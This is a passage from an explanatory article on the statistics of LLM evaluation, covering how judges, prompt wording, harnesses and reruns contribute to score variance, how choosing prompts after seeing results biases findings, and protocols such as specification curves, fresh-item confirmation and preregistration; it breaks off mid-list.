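**AILuminate** is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit organisation. Three LLM judges rated 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and their disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%. The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself but 12.4% in interaction with the judge, so a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. (Messing varied only the judge's prompt here, so these figures do not show how the four tested models react to rewording.)

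In the projection for AILuminate, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% and take nine times as many calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight reruns would take 120 times as many calls as one prompt and one judge, but would reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

Chatbot Arena collects people's votes on which of two responses is better. Messing had three LLM judges rate 4,676 of these pairs with five versions of the prompt. Naive intervals from one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt only 78% of the time. The invented example showed the same pattern. The new intervals contained the average at least 95% of the time.

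Averaging over judges and prompts also made the ratings more accurate. Agreement with the human vote rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated each response from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two responses directly. Agreement with people is stronger evidence than coverage, because the coverage test compares the LLM judges only with their own average.

MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between the 200 questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean, compared with 2.7% for the prompt terms. (In a model on the log-odds scale, the prompt's share was 6.1%.) Messing then compared three ways to allocate a fixed number of calls. The design based on the pilot added new questions until it had used all 200, and then added prompts. Running each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. When more calls were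 available, the pilot-based design's error was about half that of running every question once with one prompt.

The halved error and the prompt's 2.7% share can both hold only if the error is relative to the model's accuracy on those 200 questions. Once an evaluator has used all of them, the choice of questions adds no error, and the prompt accounts for a large part of what remains. For a conclusion about all MMLU-style questions, eliminating the prompt terms would reduce the standard error by only about 1%, so an evaluator who can still add questions should usually do that first.

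Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks for agents. Messing analysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses, counting each harness as a prompt variant because it sets the system prompt, the tools and the steps the agent follows. The leaderboard's intervals include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also included the variation between tasks and the model-by-harness interaction, no pair was clearly separated.

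The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared in one harness, this interaction adds √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points to the standard error of their difference, so a lead of less than about 10 points might not carry over to another harness. Someone who will use the same harness as the leaderboard does not need to include this term.

Treating different harnesses as equivalent prompts is also doubtful. In *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, switching the same model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points on the corrected benchmark. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the time limit was the cause. Messing estimated the interaction from runs with matching settings, which should exclude differences of this kind. But removing the cause of a difference, when an evaluator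 can find it, is better than including the difference in an interval as if it were random.

### What the intervals assume

Messing's calculation assumes that the prompt variants are interchangeable, that effects are additive except for interactions between pairs of factors, and that the random effects are independent. In simulations that broke these assumptions in four ways, the bias was at most 9%.

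The assumption that prompts are interchangeable is the hardest to defend, as the excluded MMLU variant showed. Simulations that draw prompts from the assumed distribution cannot test whether an evaluator has included the right prompts.

Small pilots are better for choosing a design than for calculating an exact interval. Messing found that a small sample led to the same general recommendations as a run eight times larger, which is plausible when one component is much larger than the others. The width of the interval depends on the size of each component, and those sizes can only be estimated roughly from a few prompts or judges. Messing's intervals can also be too wide. Because they allow for new judges and temperatures, they contained the average of a fixed panel 99% to 100% of the time in simulations.

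MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work. Messing also discloses financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC, and has accepted a position at Google DeepMind. The advice to use several judges matches the design of AILuminate's first version, but the Chatbot Arena data and Anand's independent study also support it.

### Half of the variance, or three percent

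Romanou and colleagues seem to contradict Messing's small figure for MMLU. In Brittlebench, prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for commercial ones. On MMLU, the share is over half.

Brittlebench divides the variance of single answers, each scored 1 or 0, into variation between items and variation within an item, which occurs when a model solves the item under some prompts but not others. Messing instead divides the variance of the average score. The invented example below shows how the same data can produce both kinds of figure. It assumes 80% accuracy, a standard deviation of 2 points among prompts, and a total variance of 0.16 for single answers, half of it within items.

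| Source | Variance | Share for single answers | Share for the mean: 200 items, four prompts | Share for the mean: 1,000 items, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0800 | 50% | 67% | 14% |
| Prompts | 0.0004 | 0.25% | 17% | 71% |
| Item-by-prompt and reruns | 0.0796 | 49.75% | 17% | 14% |

The bottom two rows together correspond to Brittlebench's prompt share, which is 50% here. Most of that share comes from answers that change in both directions and largely cancel in the average, and almost none comes from some prompts being better than others in general. The prompt's share of the variance of the mean depends on the number of items and prompts, rising from 17% with 200 items and four prompts to 71% with 1,000 items and one prompt. Readers therefore can't learn much about the effect of prompts from a percentage unless they know what total it is a share of and how many items and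 prompts the study used.

Since each prompt ran only once, Brittlebench's share also includes rerun noise, and Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. The share can reach 100% even if the prompt makes no difference. For example, a model that guesses at random among four options has the same 25% chance of being right on every item, so none of the variance comes from differences between items and all of it is attributed to the prompt. This may help to explain the high share for GPQA, a very hard test. The other differences from Messing's study are real, since typos and padding disturb models more than careful paraphrases do.

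Brittlebench's share is still useful to someone who relies on individual answers, because it measures how often those answers are unstable. For an average, the standard deviation among prompts, in points of accuracy, is more useful because readers can put it into the formula with their own numbers of items and prompts.

Even a correct breakdown cannot reveal an error that all the prompts share. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 LLMs rate lessons from classroom transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and the models shared much of the rest. Averaging over more prompts would make such ratings more repeatable, but not much closer to the pupils' progress.

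### Estimating the distribution of scores cheaply

To find the median or the worst 5% of scores, an evaluator needs the whole distribution of scores across prompts. Testing 100 templates on all of MMLU takes about 1.4 million calls. PromptEval, a method developed by Maia Polo and colleagues, estimates the distribution from about as many calls as two ordinary runs of MMLU.

PromptEval first samples a small share of the combinations of template and item, so that every template gets about the same number of calls and so does every item. It then fits a model from educational testing:

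P(correct) = σ(θ − β)

Here θ is how well the template works, β is how difficult the item is, and σ is the logistic function used earlier for position bias. The evaluator uses the fitted model to predict the probability of a correct answer for each combination of template and item that has not been run. A template's estimated score is the average over all items, using the actual result for each item that was run with that template and the prediction for each item that was not. The evaluator then computes the median and other quantiles from the 100 estimated scores.

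PromptEval's fitted model uses results from all the templates to estimate how difficult each item is. If a template happens to receive difficult items, a simple average would underestimate its performance, but the model adjusts for their difficulty. The simplest version estimates a separate θ for each template. More elaborate versions predict θ from features of the template's text, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its meaning, so results from one template can also inform the estimates for similar ones.

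Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on three benchmarks with complete results. With 200 calls for each model and task, about 1% of the total, it usually estimated the median score across templates accurately. The 5% and 95% quantiles needed more calls. Simply averaging each template's answers did much worse at every budget. With 200 calls, each of 100 templates gets only two answers, so its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the templates look far more different than they are.

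The formula for P(correct) has no item-by-prompt term, so it assumes that a good template raises the log-odds by the same amount on every item. The proof that PromptEval's estimates approach the true distribution depends on this formula being correct. Real templates probably break the assumption, but the tests suggest that the method still works reasonably well. PromptEval's estimates cover only the templates in the pool, so researchers still have to decide which templates to include.

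In the complete MMLU data, which cover 15 open models, scores averaged over the 57 subjects varied little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first with every template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Much of that gap may be chance, because a subject has only about 250 questions, and the best of 100 templates will always beat the worst by a wide margin if individual answers change with the wording.

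### Why the gap between best and worst misleads

Many studies report prompt sensitivity as the difference between the highest and lowest scores across prompts. This gap is easy to understand, but chance makes it positive even if the prompts have no effect, and it grows with the number of prompts. The table gives the expected gap when all prompts are equally good and each score has normally distributed rerun noise with a standard deviation of 1 point.

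| Prompts tested | Expected gap with no prompt effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 12 | 3.3 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

One point of noise is realistic, since a test with 1,000 items produces that much if the rerun variance averages 0.1 per item. A study that ran 12 equivalent prompts once each could thus report a gap of 3.3 points between the best and worst prompts and attribute all of it to wording. The gap is also a poor way to compare studies, because it will usually be larger with 100 prompts than with five even if the underlying variation is the same.

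Real reruns show gaps of this size and larger. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models 50 times on each of four benchmarks without changing the prompt. The difference between the best and worst run ranged from 1.3 to 18.6 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks. Each set-up's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across runs, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

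The 18.6-point gap, from Llama 3.1 8B on 1,319 mathematics problems, is too large to be ordinary rerun noise. The model averaged 85.6%, so if its answers were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 1 point, and the expected gap between the best and worst of 50 runs would be little more than 4 points. Something must have affected whole runs, such as a software change or a failure during a run. If each run had used a different prompt, the researchers could easily have attributed the gap to the prompts.

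### Checking for a real prompt effect

The simplest check is to run one prompt as many times as there are prompts and compare the two sets of scores. If the scores from 12 prompts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and those from 12 runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1.0, the estimated standard deviation due to the prompt is √(1.5² − 1.0²), or 1.1 points. These scores are only weak evidence that the prompt has an effect, because the ratio of the two variances is 2.25 and would have to exceed about 2.8 to be significant at the 5% level.

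*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a similar check for survey questions, comparing the standard deviation over ten reruns with the standard deviation over 30 prompt variants. Unlike the gap between best and worst, a standard deviation does not tend to grow with the size of the set. But the variants ran at temperature 0 and the reruns did not, so temperature could account for part of the difference between the two standard deviations. Using the same settings for both would avoid this problem.

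Each rerun has to generate a new response. In Anand's study, the service that passed calls to the models stored earlier responses, and 99.8% of the reruns initially returned an exact copy of the first response, so the judges seemed perfectly consistent. Anand noticed the problem because the copies also had the same response identifiers, which evaluators can record for every call.

The result of the check depends on the task. *p1* (2026), a paper on optimizing system prompts, found that variation between responses dominated on AIME, a mathematics competition. It found system prompts easier to tell apart on IFBench, a test of following instructions. An estimate of prompt variance from one test therefore can't reliably replace a pilot study on another.

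A mixed-effects model fitted to individual answers, rather than only to averages, can estimate the item, prompt, item-by-prompt and rerun variance together if the evaluator has run at least some item-prompt combinations more than once. If each combination was run only once, the model cannot separate item-by-prompt variance from rerun variance. The evaluator can still test whether some prompts are better on average, for example by randomly shuffling each item's results among the prompts many times and counting how often the prompts' averages differ at least as much as they did in the real data.

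The relevant test for comparing two models is whether one's lead over the other changes with the prompt. In the invented example with four prompts, Model A's leads were +2, −5, +7 and −4 points, each with a standard error of about 1.9. If the true lead were the same under every prompt, the squared deviations from the average lead, divided by 1.9², should add up to about 3. The sum is 26, above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the lead depends on the prompt.

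A test may find no significant difference between prompts because its sample is too small. Zhou and colleagues calculate that their comparison of two prompts, with 99 problems and five runs each, could not reliably detect an effect below about 5 points, so they do not conclude that the prompts were equally good. An evaluator who wants to show that wording makes little difference should report an interval for the size of the effect, since a non-significant result is compatible with a difference large enough to change a ranking.

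## Choosing prompts after seeing the results

An interval that allows for prompt variance is valid only if nobody chose the prompts for their scores. If a researcher runs ten templates and reports the best result, that result will tend to overstate the model's performance. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) defines the term in its title as adjusting prompts until a model produces the output a researcher wants. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses of the same data until one is statistically significant.

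Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) argued in *False-Positive Psychology* that undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data lets researchers present anything as significant. In an LLM study, researchers can also change the prompt's wording, the examples, the length limit and the scoring rule. Each new attempt may take only minutes, whereas a psychologist who rewords a questionnaire has to recruit people again.

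### Revising a prompt until it looks right

Researchers who deliberately search for a prompt that gives the result they want can easily recognise the problem. It is probably more common for a researcher to expect a persona to lower accuracy, see accuracy rise, suspect a fault in the template and rewrite it. If accuracy then falls, the result looks right and the researcher stops revising. The first template may have had a real fault, but the researcher would not have looked for it if accuracy had fallen the first time.

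This habit produces a bias even if the researcher never compares two prompts. Suppose the persona has no effect, and the difference measured with each version of the template is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who rewrites the template until the difference has the expected sign will need two versions on average. The reported difference then comes from one half of the distribution, and the mean of that half is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from zero. The reported effect will therefore average 1.6 points, although the true effect is zero.

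Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, showed that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis of one dataset, with a hypothesis fixed in advance, if they choose the details of that analysis after looking at the data. For example, a researcher who sees many refusals in the persona condition might count them as wrong answers, but would have dropped them if they had been in the other condition. The p-value is then misleading because it is valid only if the researcher would have done the same analysis whatever the data looked like.

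A researcher can reasonably revise a prompt to fix a fault that would need fixing regardless of the result, such as replies that stop before the answer. The researcher can look for such faults in both conditions, using items excluded from the final analysis and without calculating the difference between conditions.

### What the best of K prompts gains

The gain from a deliberate search is easy to calculate if K prompts are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The highest of K draws equals x if one of them is x and the other K − 1 are lower, so its expected value, in standard deviations, is

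m(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. Multiplying m(K) by the standard deviation of the noise gives the expected gain over the average prompt.

| Prompts tried | m(K) | Gain with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
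| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few attempts, so a researcher can get a misleading result after trying only a few prompts. Noise of 2 points is realistic for a test of about 250 items. This noise includes only what varies from prompt to prompt, because an easy set of items raises every prompt's score equally.

Real prompts also differ in quality. If those differences have a standard deviation of 2 points as well, the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the best-scoring of ten prompts will look 4.4 points better than average. Half of this advantage is luck, and the rest would recur with new items. In general, the share that recurs is the variance due to the prompts divided by the total variance.

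The whole 4.4 points is an error if the goal is to estimate the model's average score over reasonable prompts, but only the part due to luck is an error if the goal is to estimate its best achievable score. The same formula applies to the gap between two models. In the invented comparison of Models A and B, which tied on average, A's lead had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across prompts. Someone who tried four such prompts and kept the one most favourable to their preferred model would typically report a lead of nearly 6 points for it.

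### How often the winning prompt changes

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested whether the best prompt on one sample of questions is also best on another. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU and ran them on three small open models, using five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The table shows the results for the 200-question samples.

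| Model and test | Average rank correlation between samples | Pairs of samples with the same best prompt | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

(The paper's text describes rankings as more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but its own figures show this only for Qwen.)

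The correlation can be high even when the winner changes between samples, because it depends on all 20 prompts. Bad prompts rank near the bottom in every sample, while the top prompt varies among several good ones. A researcher can therefore rely on a test of 200 questions to eliminate poor prompts, but not to identify the best one. If the leading prompts are nearly equal, picking the wrong one lowers accuracy in use only slightly. The harm comes from reporting the winner's score on the same questions used to select it.

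Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound, which is its mean score minus its standard error across samples. They tested the rule by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. Across the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the rule did better than choosing by the mean in six, worse in four and the same in eight, which is weak support for it. Accuracies on GSM8K were suspiciously low, around 30% for Qwen, so problems extracting answers may have added to the instability.

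### A leaderboard where developers set the prompts

Some leaderboards let developers choose a favourable prompt. One is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which ranks embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many newer embedding models also take a short instruction with the text, and MTEB lets developers supply their own instructions.

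In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 of the benchmark's datasets. They had three language models write instructions and kept about 40 per dataset. They recalculated the ranking with one model using its best instruction on each dataset, while the other five used either their default instructions or their worst ones. To see how much the ranks depended on the particular datasets and instructions, they resampled both 1,000 times. The table gives the average ranks.

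| Model | All defaults | Own best, others default | Own best, others worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM mini | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Multilingual E5 large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| BGE large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| BGE base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| BGE small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The last column is more striking because it shows that any of the six models can come first. But this requires one party to choose every model's instructions, and Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present it as an upper bound. It could happen when a company compares its product with competitors, but not on a leaderboard where each developer controls one entry.

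The middle column shows a modest effect on the leaderboard. The top three models gain no places, and the two smaller BGE models gain about one each. BGE large, the paper's main example, rises from fifth place to third in a single calculation without resampling, but hardly moves on average over the resampled data.

Part of the BGE models' gain also probably comes from replacing an instruction written for another task, rather than from luck. Their default instruction on every dataset, including those for classifying tweets and film reviews, is to represent the sentence for searching relevant passages. A user could replace it too.

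Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most models' published scores were above the median for their set of instructions. They compare this to p-hacking but add that it may be unintentional, because a developer may report whatever worked best during development. Alternatively, a model may do better with its default instruction because its developers trained it on that wording. Readers cannot tell from the published scores alone whether developers searched for good instructions or the model was familiar with its usual one. Developers can also tune the model instead of the prompt, and Messing warns that they can optimise against a benchmark's noise without improving real performance.

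### Wrong conclusions from labelled texts

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how such choices affect research findings. It examines text annotation, in which social scientists have an LLM label thousands of texts and then test a hypothesis on the labels. The paper defines "LLM hacking" as any wrong conclusion, intended or not, that results from how a researcher configured the model.

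Baumann and colleagues collected 37 annotation tasks from published research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models, from one-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma up to GPT-4o, label the texts using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

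| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

(The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference.)

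These are the rates for a researcher who picks a reasonable prompt and isn't trying to cheat. False positives far exceed the 5% that a significance test is supposed to allow, because a model's labelling errors are not random. If a model tends to mislabel texts that mention a certain politician, its errors create a false difference between texts with and without that name. Random labels produce few false positives because their errors are unrelated to the groups.

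A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by trying different combinations of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination gave a significant difference. Where the difference was real, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven strongest models, a false positive was possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

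That last figure is lower than it would be if the errors were independent. Seven models with at least five prompts each give 35 or more attempts per hypothesis. If each attempt had an independent 27% chance of a false positive, nearly every hypothesis would have had at least one, but about 30% had none. Some hypotheses are therefore much less prone to false positives than others, even when someone tries every model and prompt.

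The definition of a wrong conclusion makes the error rates look somewhat worse than they are. If human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's labels give p = 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong although the evidence is nearly the same. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimated effects directly, the human and LLM estimates differed significantly in most of the wrong conclusions (58% to 66%, depending on the model).

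### Why prompts explain so little of the risk

In the same study, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. This seems to contradict the finding that someone can get almost any result by choosing the right configuration.

The figure comes from a regression that predicts whether a conclusion is wrong. Most of its predictive power came from whether the LLM's labels gave a significant difference (56.6%), the task (20.8%), the distance of the p-value from the threshold (10.2%) and the accuracy of the labels (7.7%). Whether the prompt contained solved examples contributed 0.1%, and whether it was detailed or short contributed 0.01%. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong.

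The regression therefore tests whether certain types of prompt are safer on average, not whether two paraphrases of the same type lead to different conclusions. In an invented example, five prompts each test the same ten false hypotheses, and each prompt gives a false positive on two of them, with no overlap between prompts. Every prompt has the same 20% error rate, so the choice of prompt explains none of the variation in risk. But a researcher who can choose a prompt for each hypothesis can get a false positive on all ten.

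Two other features of the study widen the gap. The 94.4% includes a choice among 18 models, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. The regression holds label accuracy constant, but a prompt may affect the risk largely by changing that accuracy. On average, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points in F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

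An honest researcher should not expect adding examples or detail to a prompt to do much to prevent a wrong conclusion. But the 1% figure doesn't mean that readers can ignore who chose the prompt, or when.

### Whether to use LLMs for analysis at all

Kosch and Feger argue that LLMs are unsuitable for most rigorous data analysis. Such analysis must be impartial and reproducible, but an LLM's output depends on biases in its training data and on small details of the prompt's phrasing. Researchers can try any number of phrasings and keep rewording a prompt until the results fit an existing hypothesis, which Kosch and Feger call "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes).

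They also think prompt-hacking is worse than p-hacking in one respect. Statistical tests are neutral, and others can uncover their misuse by repeating the analysis, whereas LLMs are not neutral, so even correct use does not guarantee a valid result. Documenting the prompts helps but does not remove this problem. They advise against using LLMs for most analysis tasks ("just don't do it"), except where an LLM is essential and its use is justified.

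Researchers who accept the risk but not the advice usually reply that a biased instrument is usable if its errors can be measured. Human annotators have biases too, as Baumann and colleagues point out, and changing their instructions can change their labels. In principle, a researcher could keep hiring annotators until the labels fit the hypothesis, but the cost makes this impractical at scale. On this view, LLMs are especially dangerous because repeated attempts are cheap, which is a reason to restrict them.

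Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) give an example of a legitimate search in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*. To get models to recognise psychological states, such as gratitude, in texts, they assembled 50 prompts from alternative definitions, instructions and coding rules. They chose the prompt whose results agreed best with human labels on a third of the texts. On another third, GPT-5.4's F1 score for gratitude was 0.87 with the best of these prompts and 0.77 with the worst. Llama 3.3 scored 0.88 and 0.76. Most of the difference between the prompts was therefore real rather than an artifact of selection. They also chose the prompt for its agreement with human labels rather than its support for a hypothesis, so the search had no built-in bias towards a particular finding.

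However, accurate labels do not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task that Baumann and colleagues studied, some configurations reached an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong ones half the time. Their tests of remedies also partly support Kosch and Feger. Using 100 human labels and no LLM produced about 10% false positives, while adding LLM labels without a statistical correction produced 30% to 40%. The corrections reduce false positives, to about 5% at best, but can raise the share of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the LLM worked best on average.

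The advice not to use LLMs is therefore reasonable for a researcher who can get enough human labels and mainly wants to avoid false positives. It is less convincing for one who can get only a few, since labels from a strong model then reduced the overall risk. A study of the LLM itself cannot fully follow the advice. It could avoid using an LLM as a judge, but the researcher still has to prompt the model being studied and needs a way to check whether the choice of prompt produced the result.

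### Running every defensible choice

One check is to run the analysis with every defensible set of choices instead of just one. Steegen and colleagues (2016) called this a multiverse analysis. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a version called the specification curve, which plots the estimates in order of size and marks below each one the choices that produced it.

Suppose an LLM study has six possible wordings, two option orders and two scoring rules, which make 24 specifications, and the paper reports that a persona lowers accuracy by 6 points. If the 24 estimates run from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss, with a median loss of 1 point, the published figure is the most extreme of the set. The marks below the curve may also show why. If all the large losses come from one scoring rule, the persona probably changed the form of the answers. Mohammadi's test of the word "only" in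 1,024 wordings resembled a specification curve.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, object that reporting results across a set of prompt wordings does not prevent p-hacking, because researchers also choose the set. They can leave out wordings that undermine the result and present the rest as a robustness check. The objection is correct about sets that researchers pick by hand after seeing the results. It is weaker if a stated rule generates the set, or if researchers publish their materials so that critics can add the missing wordings.

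A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that every specification shares, such as a request for brief answers in all 24 versions of the persona prompt. The number of significant results does not measure the strength of the evidence, because 24 analyses of the same items are not 24 independent studies. Including prompts that pose a different task can make a sound result look fragile, much as the variant without an answer-format instruction did in Messing's MMLU data.

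### Confirming the choice on fresh items

A researcher who has chosen a prompt can test it once on items that were not used to choose it. Anglin and colleagues set aside the last third of their texts for this purpose. They divided the texts by writer, so that the prompt was not tested on writers whose other texts had been used to choose it.

In the example with ten prompts, the winner looked 4.4 points better than average. On fresh items, its expected advantage falls to 2.2 points, because the part due to luck doesn't carry over. The part that remains is a real effect of the prompt, so a successful confirmation doesn't show that the prompt is typical. A leading question, or a prompt that really favours one model, will have the same effect on new items from the same source, so only testing other prompts can reveal this kind of artifact.

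Fresh items also offer protection only if researchers have not already looked at them. A researcher can score the reserved items in private, try more prompts, and report the final attempt as the first. Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a prompt and then testing it on the next suitable model that a company releases, since nobody can run that test before the release. In their data, the median wait for such a model was about ten days.

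Thomas and colleagues tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model had to say which of 100 peer reviews were AI-generated, but all of them were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, it judged which of two consecutive food diaries was lower in calories, and the second day was lower about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. A hack that succeeded on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In a preregistered test, hacks failed in six of seven cases.

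The diary result is weaker evidence about new models than it seems. The published results contain 184 usable combinations of model and configuration for this task, and 44 (24%) reached the threshold. After a successful hack, the next model reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so a configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. With 100 pairs, random guessing would reach 53% almost a third of the time, so most of these hacks were probably luck, which testing the same model on fresh diaries would have exposed. For the reviews, the rate was 12% overall and 26% after a hack, so some configurations may have had a bias that carried over to the next model, though the numbers are small.

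Testing on the next model also changes which model the result is about. This suits a researcher who uses an LLM as a tool and would accept any good one. But if the claim is about GPT-5, failing to find the effect in its successor may mean either that the original result was an artifact or that the two models differ.

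## Protocols for writing, fixing and reporting prompts

Researchers have proposed several procedures for writing sound prompts, most of them borrowed from content analysis, psychology and clinical trials. These procedures complement tests on fresh items, which can show that a prompt's advantage was luck but not how to write a sound prompt.

### Writing a prompt the way coders write a codebook

Researchers who label texts by hand use a codebook, a document that defines each label. Two people apply a draft of it to the same texts independently, discuss where they disagree, and revise the definitions until their labels match well enough. *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop*, an article in Communications of the ACM, adapts this procedure to prompts in four phases:

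1. Set up a working pipeline with any reasonable prompt.
2. Decide what makes a response good. At least two people rate a sample of responses independently, measure their agreement, and revise the criteria until they agree.
3. Revise the prompt. The same people, ideally, rate responses to new inputs, and they change the prompt until a set share of the responses meets the criteria.
4. Optionally, have different people check random samples from the whole pipeline.

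Researchers write the criteria before the prompt so that they cannot relax the criteria to suit the model's output. Involving a second person makes it harder to keep rewriting the prompt until the result looks right, because that person must accept the reason for each change.

In one demonstration, the model Mistral had to rewrite questions from TruthfulQA in five different ways without changing their meaning, which is the same task as producing prompt variants. Two researchers started with 50 rewrites of ten questions and needed three rounds to agree on what counted as relevant and diverse. With the first prompt, about half of the outputs met these criteria. The researchers then added the criteria and more details about the application to the prompt, and after two more rounds at least 80% of the outputs met the criteria.

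The prompt clearly improved, but the demonstration doesn't show that the procedure caused the improvement, because nobody compared it with a single researcher making the same number of revisions. A senior researcher also made small changes for readability during the final check, so the finished prompt differed slightly from the one the two raters had assessed. Small changes can matter, so it would be safer to validate the prompt after all editing is done. The article estimates that the procedure costs at least three times as much as ordinary prompt writing.

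The method suits labelling tasks and prompts for LLM judges, where people can describe a good response. In a comparison of models, it can help remove bad variants, but a prompt that two careful people approve may still favour one model.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats the LLM as a coder whose labels vary, rather than looking for a single good prompt. It traces the variation to five sources: a vague definition of what to label, the wording and layout of the prompt, the biases of the particular model, how the label is extracted from the output, and how a system combines several outputs. In its protocol, the researcher first writes a clear rubric, ideally with concrete examples for each point on the scale. The researcher then sets a number of prompts (P), repeated samples (S) and models (M), combines the labels by a stated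 rule, and reports how well they agree across prompts, samples and models. With three of each, labeling one text takes 27 calls.

In tests on typical tasks from business strategy research, Camuffo and colleagues found that choices such as phrasing and model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of the problem than of averaging as a remedy. Doshi and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, provide better support for averaging. They had LLMs assess business models and found that individual ratings were often inconsistent and biased, but that ratings combined across models, prompts and assigned roles came closer to the judgments of human experts.

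Averaging over models makes sense when the LLM is only a tool. In a comparison of two models, it would remove the difference under study, so only P and S still apply. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the models share, so Camuffo and colleagues recommend combining their protocol with statistical corrections based on human labels. They advise against using LLM labels for decisions such as hiring or clinical diagnosis, and for concepts whose meaning experts dispute.

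### Committing to a prompt in advance

A preregistration is a dated public record of a study's hypotheses, materials and analysis, made before the researchers collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for studies that treat LLMs as experimental participants. It asks for:

- the exact model version, the settings, the retry limits and the date of access
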